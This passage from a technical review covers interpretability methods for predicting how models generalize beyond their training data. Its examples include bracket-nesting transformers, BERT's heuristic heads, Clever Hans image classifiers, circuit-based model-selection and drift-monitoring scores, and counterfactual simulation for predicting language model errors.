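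The researchers suspect a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on others. Two observations support this. First, all 18 models were trained without weight decay. Weight decay removed leftover memorized answers in the addition networks, and every one-layer model trained with it learned to count. Second, many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase, which the researchers confirmed on individual strings at the few points in training where they had saved copies of the models.

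The outputs also fit a simpler description. A model that answers true only if the counts match *and* the string begins with an opening bracket would get every familiar string right. On the OOD strings the counts always match, so its answer would depend only on the first symbol. It would use the first-symbol check everywhere and suppress nothing. The check would be redundant on familiar strings, so it would cause no errors for training to correct.

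Both descriptions predict the same label for every possible string, so only internal analysis could show which is right, and Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit. Under either description, a check that does not affect the ordinary test score determines the answer on unfamiliar inputs. The check is a partial test of nesting, since a string that begins with a closing bracket violates nesting at position 1. It catches "))((" but misses "())(".

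### When disabling a predictive head improves the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model worse at nesting. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions. This time they sorted the models by how their heads behaved on the OOD strings.

Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads got better, even though both kinds of head predicted nesting about equally well. The same happened when the researchers disabled one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

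The string "())(" illustrates a possible reason. Its last position is not a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to positions 1, 2 and 4 and ignores position 3, the only evidence that the string breaks the nesting rule. Equal attention would give position 3 the same weight as the others. Every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the head makes this mistake on all of them, whereas on many familiar strings it attends to the violations. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Alternatively, they suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning to nest. They do not think the heads are leftovers, because weight decay made them more common.

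The surprising result depends on how the heads are sorted. For the predictions, the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings. When they used the same sorting for the ablations, disabling either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The difference may arise because a quarter of the heads that matched the sign on familiar strings switched to marking violations on the OOD strings. The heads that interfere with nesting are those that keep matching the sign.

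In the question-forming models, disabling the heads that predicted the rule changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect, so the heads had no measurable effect on the rule.

The effect of an ablation on familiar inputs also poorly predicted its effect on other inputs. Equal attention lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed their OOD accuracy substantially. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. A low correlation is partly to be expected, because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. Still, an analyst who disables a head and sees no change on familiar inputs may be wrong to dismiss the head as unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on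 others.

A BERT model trained on MNLI shows the same gap on a larger scale. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed different sets of attention heads from the model while trying to preserve its outputs on ordinary sentence pairs. With half the components removed, the reduced models scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one group of HANS pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Every reduced model kept the same nine heads, even those that could no longer go beyond the heuristics at all. Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, which is consistent with a word-overlap heuristic.

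An engineer might therefore try to improve BERT by deleting these heads. Bhaskar and colleagues disabled them in the full model:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| That head and two others | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The better rule apparently depends on the heads that implement the heuristic. A model has to detect that two sentences share words before it can check whether those words have the same roles. BERT learned the overlap heads early and later improved on HANS by adding heads that use their output. In the addition networks, by contrast, the rule and the memorized answers competed until training removed one of them. A heuristic mechanism that remains after training may therefore be a harmful leftover or an essential part of a better rule, and ablating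 it on ordinary test items might not show which.

### The case for prediction without a causal account

Researchers usually judge an explanation of a network by its faithfulness, which they test by intervening on the parts it names. Li and colleagues propose judging it instead by whether it predicts what the model will do with unseen inputs. A sign-matching head fails the first standard because it does not carry out the nesting rule, but it passes the second because models that have one usually follow that rule. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, argued that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model's behavior.

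They support this with a comparison to genetics. Correlational studies can link inherited traits, such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, before anyone has worked out the mechanism. Interventions can also mislead, because editing a single gene may trigger a cell's defenses against tumors, leaving surviving cells that are unusual in ways the experimenter did not intend. Li and colleagues see no reason why isolating one mechanism in a neural network should be easier. They would also like internal analysis to identify the conditions under which AI models fail, because engineers can use an instrument safely if they know those conditions.

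This goal is reasonable, and the experiments show that internal evidence can meet it without a complete causal account. In the bracket task, attention patterns led to predictions that could have failed but mostly held. Lee and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they rate attention analysis as not falsifiable, reproducible or predictive.

But a correlation holds only for models like those in which someone has measured it. Li and colleagues could check theirs because they had trained hundreds of models and knew how each behaved on the OOD strings, whereas a developer with a single large model has no such population. The correlation may also weaken when training changes, judging by the drop from 0.85 to 0.73. Nor can an engineer tell from a correlation what to repair. Amplifying the sign-matching heads to strengthen nesting might well weaken it.

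The prediction also depended on first answering a harder question, which is what rules a model might have learned. Li and colleagues had to suspect that a model might be counting brackets or checking their nesting before they could define a violation. Anyone who suspects this can test the model on "())(" and a few dozen similar strings to find out which rule it follows, without access to its attention. The general attention statistics did not use the definition of a violation and predicted slightly better than the heads, but the classifier had to be trained on other models whose OOD behavior was already known.

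For larger models, the evidence on causal and correlational signals is mixed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of correct answers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

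## Image classifiers that rely on incidental cues, and internal scores that rank them

Image classifiers, like the text models that relied on word overlap, can get new test items right by using a rule that fits the data but not the task. Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts that the horse was reading the questioners' facial expressions and failed when it could not see a face.

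### A classifier that recognized horses by a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses in the test set with excellent accuracy.

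The researchers used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backward from a model's output and divides it among the pixels of the image:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for "horse" on image x, and R_p is the part of that score assigned to pixel p. Plotting R_p for every pixel gives a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

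Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

A heatmap explains one decision, and nobody can closely inspect thousands of them. The researchers therefore computed heatmaps for all the horse images and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. The algorithm found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in a portrait-format image, and a tag in a landscape-format image. The classifier was combining several partial rules. The tag alone cannot explain the classifier's high score, since about four-fifths of the horse images had no tag.

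Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the network that the researchers had missed when they looked at heatmaps one by one. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the borders of non-square ones. In pictures of airplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The edits that confirmed both shortcuts were behavioral tests, but the researchers used the heatmaps to choose what to edit. Without the heatmaps, they would have had to think of the tag themselves, or cover one part after another of many images to see which parts mattered. Even with the heatmaps, a person has to judge whether a highlighted region is relevant to the task. Relying on hurdles is less obviously wrong than relying on a tag, but a classifier that relies on hurdles will miss horses in a field.

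### Why a shortcut passes the held-out test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules work only on the training data, and a lookup table of the training images is an extreme case. Shortcuts and the intended rule both work on new images from the same source, but only the intended rule still works when the source changes.

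The tag rule, unlike a table, covers every image with a tag, including images the classifier has never seen. If a developer holds out 1,000 horse images at random and 200 of them have a tag, the rule gets those 200 right, while a table gets none of them right unless the test images leaked into the training data, as MATH-500 problems did for the Qwen models. To expose the tag rule, a tester needs images of horses that have no tag, or images with a tag that don't show a horse.

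### Estimating accuracy from outputs alone

Developers often have images from the setting where they plan to use a classifier, but no labels for them. Several behavioral methods try to estimate accuracy in that setting or rank models by it.

The simplest way to rank the models is to assume that the one with the highest accuracy on familiar images will also do best on new ones. *Average thresholded confidence* instead uses labeled familiar images to set a confidence threshold. If a model gets 90% of those images right, the threshold is set so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 90% of them. If the model's confidence exceeds that threshold on only 70% of the new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 70%. Agreement methods compare several models' answers on the new images, assuming that models that disagree more are probably less accurate.

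*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested MOVAL, a confidence-based tool, on six tasks and 6,572 test scenarios, including skin lesions from different sites and brain or body scans from different MRI scanners. It reports promising results but presents the tool as an aid to deployment decisions, not a guarantee of safety. A shortcut can still make a model confidently wrong. If a classifier relies on a tag to recognize horses, the same tag on a car could raise the score for "horse" just as much.

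### The Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to rank models by their circuits instead. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. They reasoned that a model that recognizes dogs the same way in photographs and paintings is more likely to recognize them in cartoons.

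They compute the *Circuit Alignment Score* in three steps:

1. **Extract a circuit for each class in each style.** The researchers freeze a pretrained network and train small additional layers that they insert at a few points, mostly late in the network. They switch off one unit at a time, measure how much the score for the right class changes, and keep the 30 units per layer with the largest effects. They then switch off each of these units again to see how much it affects the chosen units in the next layer. The units and the links between them form a graph.
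2. **Compare the graphs.** A *graph kernel* is a function that measures how similar two graphs are, here from 0 to 1. The main kernel counts the small tree-shaped patterns that the two graphs share.
3. **Subtract.** The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

As a formula, with c classes:

CAS = (1/c) × Σ Sᵢᵢ − [1/(c(c − 1))] × Σ Sᵢⱼ (the second sum runs over all i ≠ j)

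Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The values below are an invented example with two classes.

| | Dog, paintings | Horse, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog, photographs** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Horse, photographs** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same-class average is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70 and the cross-class average is (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, so the score is 0.45. Two problems could lower it to 0.25. If the horse circuit changed between styles and its similarity fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the same-class average would fall to 0.50. Banerjee and colleagues call this *circuit drift*. In *circuit entanglement*, the circuits for dogs and horses become more alike. If the cross-class values rose to 0.5 and 0.4, their average would rise to 0.45. The matrix shows which problem occurred and which classes are affected, but not the cue behind it.

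The researchers calculated the score for 48 models, covering four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings. They trained each model on three PACS styles and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation between score and accuracy, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.88 over the four styles. The correlation was lower for three standard measures of how similar a model's activations are across styles (0.58 for CKA, 0.23 for SVCCA and 0.14 for RSA). Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures don't distinguish between networks that compute similar activations in different ways.

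Accuracy on familiar images, which needs no internal analysis, did better than activation similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An agreement method reached 0.72 and average thresholded confidence 0.58. The circuit score also came first on two harder datasets, with 0.82 against 0.68 for accuracy on familiar images on Office-Home (65 classes), and 0.79 against 0.62 on DomainNet (345 classes).

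The circuits were reasonably stable. Those extracted repeatedly from different images in the same PACS style differed by 0.10 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical, while circuits from different styles differed by 0.50, so random variation in the extraction is unlikely to explain most of the result.

### What the score needs and what it assumes

Banerjee and colleagues' method requires labeled images, although they describe it as prediction from a model's weights alone. The first step uses these images to measure each unit's effect on the right class. Their general formula also compares circuits from the training data with circuits from each new domain, which would require images from that domain.

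In the experiments, they avoided this by comparing only the training styles with one another. To predict accuracy on cartoons, they averaged the score over the three pairings of the photograph, painting and sketch styles. They needed labeled images in those styles but no cartoons. With only one training style, the rank correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, so a developer whose data come from a single source would lose most of the benefit.

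This procedure also gives each trained model a single score that does not depend on the new images, so it can help researchers choose between models but cannot show in which new setting a given model will perform worst.

The link from score to accuracy is an assumption. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, as they sample more domains, the ranking of models by measured score approaches the ranking by average score over all domains. To conclude anything about accuracy, they also need the following:

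if accuracy(A) > accuracy(B), then average score(A) > average score(B)

They checked this empirically and found a correlation of 0.88, so it holds approximately, with some pairs in the wrong order. Their theoretical support covers only a model that classifies every image in every domain correctly, and the proof also requires that any two domains share some possible images of each class. PACS fits this requirement poorly, because they measured almost no overlap between its photographs and sketches.

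A circuit can be stable across styles and still use the wrong features. If the horses in all three training styles had the same tag, a tag-detecting circuit could look similar in each style and earn a high score. The method has no obvious way to detect a cue that all the training domains share, though it can detect one that varies among them.

The reported correlations are probably somewhat optimistic too, because the number of units kept per layer was tuned to maximize the correlation with accuracy in the new domain. A developer without labels from that domain could not do this. On PACS, the correlation was 0.71 with 5 units per layer, 0.88 with 30 and 0.83 with 164. On DomainNet, 164 units per layer gave the highest correlation. With 20 to 40 units, close to the PACS setting, the correlation was only 0.65 to 0.70, still above the 0.62 for accuracy on familiar data.

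The mix of models could also have made prediction easier, as it did for the bracket models. Ordinary training gave low scores and low accuracy, while invariant risk minimization, a method meant to make models use features that work in every domain, gave high values of both. But the score also ranked architectures trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Banerjee and colleagues used a single random seed, so no two of their models differed only by chance, whereas the hundred copies of BERT did. They also expect that using the score to separate models trained by the same method will require more domains.

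### Choosing a model by the depth of its circuit

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed two other circuit scores, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterward. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Both scores use unlabeled images from the new setting.

PaperNotes' *Inside-Out*, a summary of the paper, gives the formulas. Each link e in the network receives a weight that measures how much the output changes without it:

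c(e) = average over images of KL(output without e, normal output)

KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are. This comparison requires no labels because it uses the model's own normal output as the reference. Peng and colleagues estimated the weights with a more careful method related to attribution patching.

They found that models that did well on new images relied more on deep layers, and models that did badly relied more on shallow ones. A plausible reason is that deep layers represent more abstract properties, such as what an object is, while shallow layers respond to colors and textures that change with the style. *Dependency Depth Bias* expresses the balance as one number:

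DDB = log(total weight of deep links / total weight of shallow links)

The score is 0 when the deep and shallow totals are equal and, with the natural logarithm, about 3 when the deep total is 20 times the shallow one. The main version counts only the links that lead to the output.

Peng and colleagues tested it on three datasets: PACS, Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals), and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from cameras in different places). The table shows average rank correlations with accuracy on new images (or with F1, a related measure, on Terra Incognita), calculated from the individual results in the supplement to *Inside-Out*.

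| Dataset | Dependency Depth Bias | Accuracy on familiar images | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Accuracy on familiar data ranked the models almost as well as the circuit score did on PACS, and thresholded confidence came similarly close on Camelyon17. The circuit score's main advantage is its consistency, because neither alternative did well on all three datasets and a developer without labels would not know which one to trust.

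The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 13.4% over existing measures. According to PaperNotes, Dependency Depth Bias averaged 0.766 across three correlation measures, while familiar accuracy, the best alternative, averaged 0.632. The 13.4% is the difference between these two averages, not a relative gain.

The candidate models also varied widely in accuracy on new PACS styles. Those with no pretraining averaged 20%, and those that began from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, averaged about 69%. Any measure that separates the well-pretrained models from the others will have a high correlation. Developers mostly choose among good candidates, and an average over the whole pool is weak evidence of how well the score ranks those. The correlation also depends on where the line between deep and shallow layers is drawn. In a version of the score that counts only links among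 deep or among shallow layers, moving this line reduced the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.63.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on vision transformers. The Circuit Alignment Score led slightly on PACS (0.91 against 0.89) and by more on DomainNet (0.74 against 0.63). One method used labeled images in several training styles and the other used unlabeled images in the new style, so the comparison is not quite even.

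### Monitoring a model after deployment

Once a model is in use, its developer wants to know whether it still works as the incoming images change. Peng and colleagues' *Circuit Shift Score* compares the model's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones:

CSS = distance between the circuit on familiar images and the circuit on new images

The best version ranks all links by weight on each set of images and correlates the two rankings. A lower correlation means a larger shift. In a circuit with four links, halving every weight leaves the order unchanged, so the correlation is 1. Swapping the two middle links gives a correlation of 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. The score therefore responds to changes in the links' order of importance, but not to a general weakening of all of them.

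For each dataset, the researchers took one model and measured how well the score ranked different sets of new images by the model's accuracy on them. FMoW is a collection of satellite images, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. PaperNotes gives these rank correlations:

| Dataset | Sets of new images | Circuit Shift Score | Leading output-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
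| Camelyon17 | 34 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| FMoW | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | 27 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The average gain of 34.1 points that Peng and colleagues report therefore comes mostly from PACS and Camelyon17. The PACS figure is weaker than it looks because its nine test sets cover only three kinds of change. The model had trained on sketches, and the researchers made the sets by randomly dividing the paintings, cartoons and photographs into three parts each. Parts of the same style should give similar results. Camelyon17 provides better evidence, because its 34 slides come from different patients in five hospitals, and output-based measures failed badly there. On ImageNet, where most of the new sets were photographs with added blur, snow or frost, confidence worked just as well.

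To turn the score into an alarm, a developer must choose how large a shift should trigger it. Peng and colleagues set this threshold using artificially altered images, such as blurred or cartoon-like versions. Their alarm's F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was about 45% better than the best alternative's in the range of performance they considered clinically acceptable. The threshold could be wrong if real changes don't resemble the artificial ones.

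Monitoring circuits is also slower than monitoring confidence. Finding the circuit for a batch of 32 images took 1,585 milliseconds on one graphics processor, while the ordinary pass that provides confidence took 123 milliseconds. A simpler approximation would make finding the circuit about five times faster. The extra time hardly matters for a hospital that checks its model once a week.

### From a correlation to a choice

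*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) argues that detailed analysis of circuits often fails to provide useful warnings, and compares its own approach to medical biomarkers, which can predict an illness without explaining it. Among pretrained versions of the same image model, it recommends the one whose activations on familiar images have a higher effective dimension, meaning roughly that the activations for each class spread out in more directions. Measuring this requires no images from the new setting and no circuit analysis. The poor results for CKA, SVCCA and RSA do not count against this approach, because those measures compare activations between domains, while effective dimension describes their shape within one.

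A measure can correlate strongly with generalization across many models and still lead to a poor choice among them. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) studied measures computed on training data, including one that correlated positively with generalization on most tasks. Using that measure to choose models for new biological data sometimes improved the choice and sometimes made it worse, and in some cases it favored degenerate models. The paper recommends treating any such measure as a supplementary check until it beats ordinary validation at choosing the model to deploy.

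The Circuit Alignment Score passes that test by a small margin in the one case where Banerjee and colleagues report it. With cartoons as the new style, a developer who labeled some cartoons could have found the best of the 48 models by testing the top 5 by circuit score. Ranking by accuracy on familiar images would have required testing 7, and ranking by thresholded confidence 18. The circuit score therefore saved testing two models compared with accuracy, but extracting the circuits took thousands of passes through the network for every class, up to 6,144 for one architecture.

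## Predicting which altered problems a language model will get wrong

The circuit scores for image classifiers rank whole models or whole sets of images, but someone who asks a language model a question needs to know whether that particular answer is wrong. The usual behavioral clue is the model's confidence, which can stay high when the answer is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for internal signs that a model is still solving a problem the way that worked on familiar versions.

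Huang and colleagues tested this idea on individual answers. They found an internal variable that carries the answer on familiar prompts, then checked whether an altered prompt still produced that variable.

### Swapping one check inside the model

In one of their tasks, the model reads a price range and the price of an item, and answers whether the price falls within the range. Earlier work on another language model suggested that it makes two checks:

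- **L:** the price is above the lower bound.
- **U:** the price is below the upper bound.

The model answers yes if both are true. Researchers can test such an account with an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that seems to carry one variable.

Suppose the range is 8 to 12 and the price is 6. The lower-bound check L is false and the upper-bound check U is true, so the answer is no. In a second prompt, the range is 5 to 10 and the price is 7, so both checks are true. If a researcher copies only L from the second prompt into the first, both checks become true in the first prompt, and the model should switch to yes even though 6 is still outside the range.

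If L lies along a single direction q of length 1, the swap is:

new activation = h + (q·h′ − q·h) × q

Here h is the activation in the prompt that receives the swap, h′ is the activation in the other prompt, and q·h measures how far h extends along q. The swap leaves the rest of h unchanged. Using 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, Huang and colleagues searched for directions whose swap gave the answer that the two-check account predicts.

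*Counterfactual simulation* uses the same swap on a new prompt whose answer nobody has checked. Suppose the prices are now in pounds, the range is 5 to 10, the price is 12, and the model wrongly answers yes. If that answer came from the two checks, U must have been true inside the model. The researchers copy U from this prompt into a familiar one where L is true and U is false, such as a price of 15 with a range of 5 to 10. If the familiar prompt's answer changes to yes, the model's answer agreed with its internal check. If it remains no, the model answered yes for some other reason, which suggests an error. They repeat the swap with k familiar prompts:

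score = number of swaps that give the predicted answer / k

The method needs no labels for the altered prompts and no examples of wrong answers. However, it measures whether the answer agrees with the internal variable, and that variable can be wrong. If the model had computed U as true for the price of 12 and then used it normally, every swap would succeed and the wrong answer would get a high score.

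The account of the task was also incomplete because, as Huang and colleagues noticed, the model may skip the upper-bound check when the lower-bound check has already failed.

Repeating the swap makes each prediction take about k times as much compute as reading the model's confidence. *Value probing* takes less compute. It trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. An activation midway between "true" and "false" gets a low score. On altered prompts, value probing generally did worse than counterfactual simulation.

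### Ten altered conditions

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and altered each in two ways that should not change how to solve it.

| Task | Accuracy on familiar prompts | First alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is in a range | 96% | Another currency symbol: 91% | Typos: 80% |
| Pick the name that appears only once in a sentence | 98% | Chinese names: 83% | Reworded prompt: 71% |
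| Name a city's country | 90% | Labels in another language: 86% | Different example cities: 78% |
| Answer MMLU exam questions | 65% | Renamed options: 60% | Misleading extra option: 55% |
| Obey an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passages: 96% | Reworded prompt: 92% |

The comparison used AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered conditions and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

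The baselines were output confidence and probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the price task with familiar prompts, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955, counterfactual simulation 0.907, and confidence 0.804 at best. With another currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and confidence to 0.631, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned cues that accompany errors in the familiar wording but are much less informative in the new one.

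Confidence still did better on some tasks. With longer Harry Potter passages, it scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence led by 0.810 to 0.785, but it trailed by 0.770 to 0.810 when the misleading extra option was added. Huang and colleagues conclude that the causal methods have no overall advantage on MMLU. The exam's subjects range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism explains how the model selects an option, but not how it works out which option is right.

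The results on altered prompts come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also measured confidence in a 70-billion-parameter model but did not run counterfactual simulation on it because of the amount of compute required.

### Alterations chosen because they cause errors

Huang and colleagues chose alterations that noticeably lowered accuracy, because a method for predicting errors can only be tested if the model makes some. But this choice favors counterfactual simulation, as one of their additional experiments indicates. In the city task, where the prompt begins with two example cities from the same country, they varied that country.

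| Country of the example cities | Accuracy (90% on familiar prompts) | AUC-ROC of confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

When accuracy barely dropped, the two methods were nearly tied. Counterfactual simulation did much better only on the examples from Panama and Suriname, because confidence got worse while the internal score held steady. This helps if a developer is worried about severe changes in the input. But for the milder variations that users introduce every day, an average over harmful alterations probably overstates the benefit.

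The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is far from normal use. Suppose a score catches 85% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 15% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers from a model that is 96% accurate, the score would flag 34 of the 40 errors along with 144 correct answers. AUC-ROC does not reveal that most flagged answers would be correct, because it does not depend on how common errors are.

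### The same sum in digits and in words

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to propose a mechanism for the task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only a format in which the model already does well. They gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats, so 44 + 22 also appeared as "forty-four plus twenty-two" and as the same words in Spanish and Italian. The typical model solved 87.4% of the problems in digits but far fewer in words.

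De Varda and colleagues asked whether the use of a shared circuit predicts which problems a model will fail, whereas Naganna and colleagues started from known failures. For every problem, de Varda and colleagues swapped plus and minus signs, turning 44 + 22 into 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answers to both versions. They then scored each neuron by attribution patching, which estimates how much the neuron moves the model's preference from one answer to the other. Because the procedure never uses the right answer, it also works in formats where the model is usually wrong.

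The *numeric circuit* consists of the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. The researchers then defined two measures:

overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in at least one of them

loading = sum of one problem's attribution scores over the neurons in the numeric circuit

Overlap compares the circuits for two whole formats. If the English and numeric circuits had 100 neurons each and shared 25, the overlap would be 25/175, or 0.14. Loading measures how much the model relies on the numeric circuit for one problem.

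| Language | Median accuracy | Average overlap | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | Variation explained by loading | Variation explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Models whose circuits overlapped more between formats were more accurate in English and Spanish. With only 13 models, these correlations are uncertain, and general ability could explain part of them. A more capable model may both process number words better and use more of the same circuit across formats.

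The predictions for single problems are more informative because they compare problems within the same model. Problems that a model solved in English had significantly higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. The researchers checked this with activation patching, copying the numeric circuit's activations from each original problem into its sign-flipped version. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. For random neurons, this relation was much weaker.

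The last two columns of the table compare loading with a simple behavioral rival in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and it rises as the model becomes less certain. It is easier to compute than loading and explained slightly more of the variation in English, nearly four times as much in Spanish and nearly twice as much in Italian. Loading still added some information in all three languages after the researchers accounted for entropy, average answer probability and two probes. Loading also did at least as well as either probe, although the probes had learned from 2,000 problems with answers labeled right or wrong.

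### Why failure is easier to predict than success

The model almost always got a problem wrong when the problem's loading on the numeric circuit was low. It was more likely to be right when the loading was high, but still often failed, because the circuit does only one of the necessary steps. To answer "quarantaquattro più ventidue", the model has to understand the Italian number words, calculate 66 and write the result in Italian. If the neurons that do the calculation are inactive, the model probably has no other way to get the answer. Even when they are active, it can misread a number or write the wrong word.

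The low accuracy in words also makes failure easier to predict. For the typical model in Italian, predicting failure on every problem would be right 93% of the time. A low loading therefore adds less to the prediction in Italian than in English, where the typical model solves more than a third of the problems.

The numeric circuit also has to come from problems that the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from correctly solved problems gave correlations of 0.30 to 0.38 with accuracy in the three languages, while one from failed problems gave −0.05 to 0.11. But any of the four formats, not only digits, could supply a useful circuit if the researchers selected problems on which the model had 80% accuracy.

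These results don't identify what the shared circuit computes. It could consist of the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, since a model could use the same heuristics in both formats. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measure which neurons two formats share and cannot infer the procedure behind them.

### Stable and modular circuits

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun (2025) compared circuits across different versions of a task. For each version, he estimated how much the error grows without each connection in the model, and ranked the connections by importance. *Circuit stability* is the average rank correlation between versions. A model that applies one method throughout should have similar rankings.

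He studied Gemma-2-2B on addition problems, divided into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. The model's circuits for sums with the longer number first differed from those for sums with the shorter number first. This suggests that the model had not learned that order doesn't matter in addition. Its accuracy was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% with the order reversed.

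The model's accuracy could differ widely between problems it solved with similar circuits. Sums of two equally long numbers formed a single cluster, but accuracy within it fell from 94% with two digits to 22% with eight. Sun attributes such declines to errors that accumulate as the model reuses the same components. Circuit stability could therefore be used to distinguish kinds of problem, but not to predict where a shared method would start to fail.

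An analyst has to know the rules of a task to tell whether instability in a model's circuits is harmful. In logical expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, parentheses do not change the meaning, so a model should treat both forms alike. Phi-1.5 used different circuits for them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. Parentheses matter once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "(not True) and False" is false. The model again used different circuits, as it should, and its accuracy stayed steady.

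Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* proposed a related measure for tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways. The *Compositional Modularity Index* uses activation patching to measure how consistently changing one part of an input affects a model's representations. For instance, replacing "walk" with "jump" should have much the same effect in "walk twice" as in "walk left". Across four kinds of transformer and two benchmarks, the index had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations.

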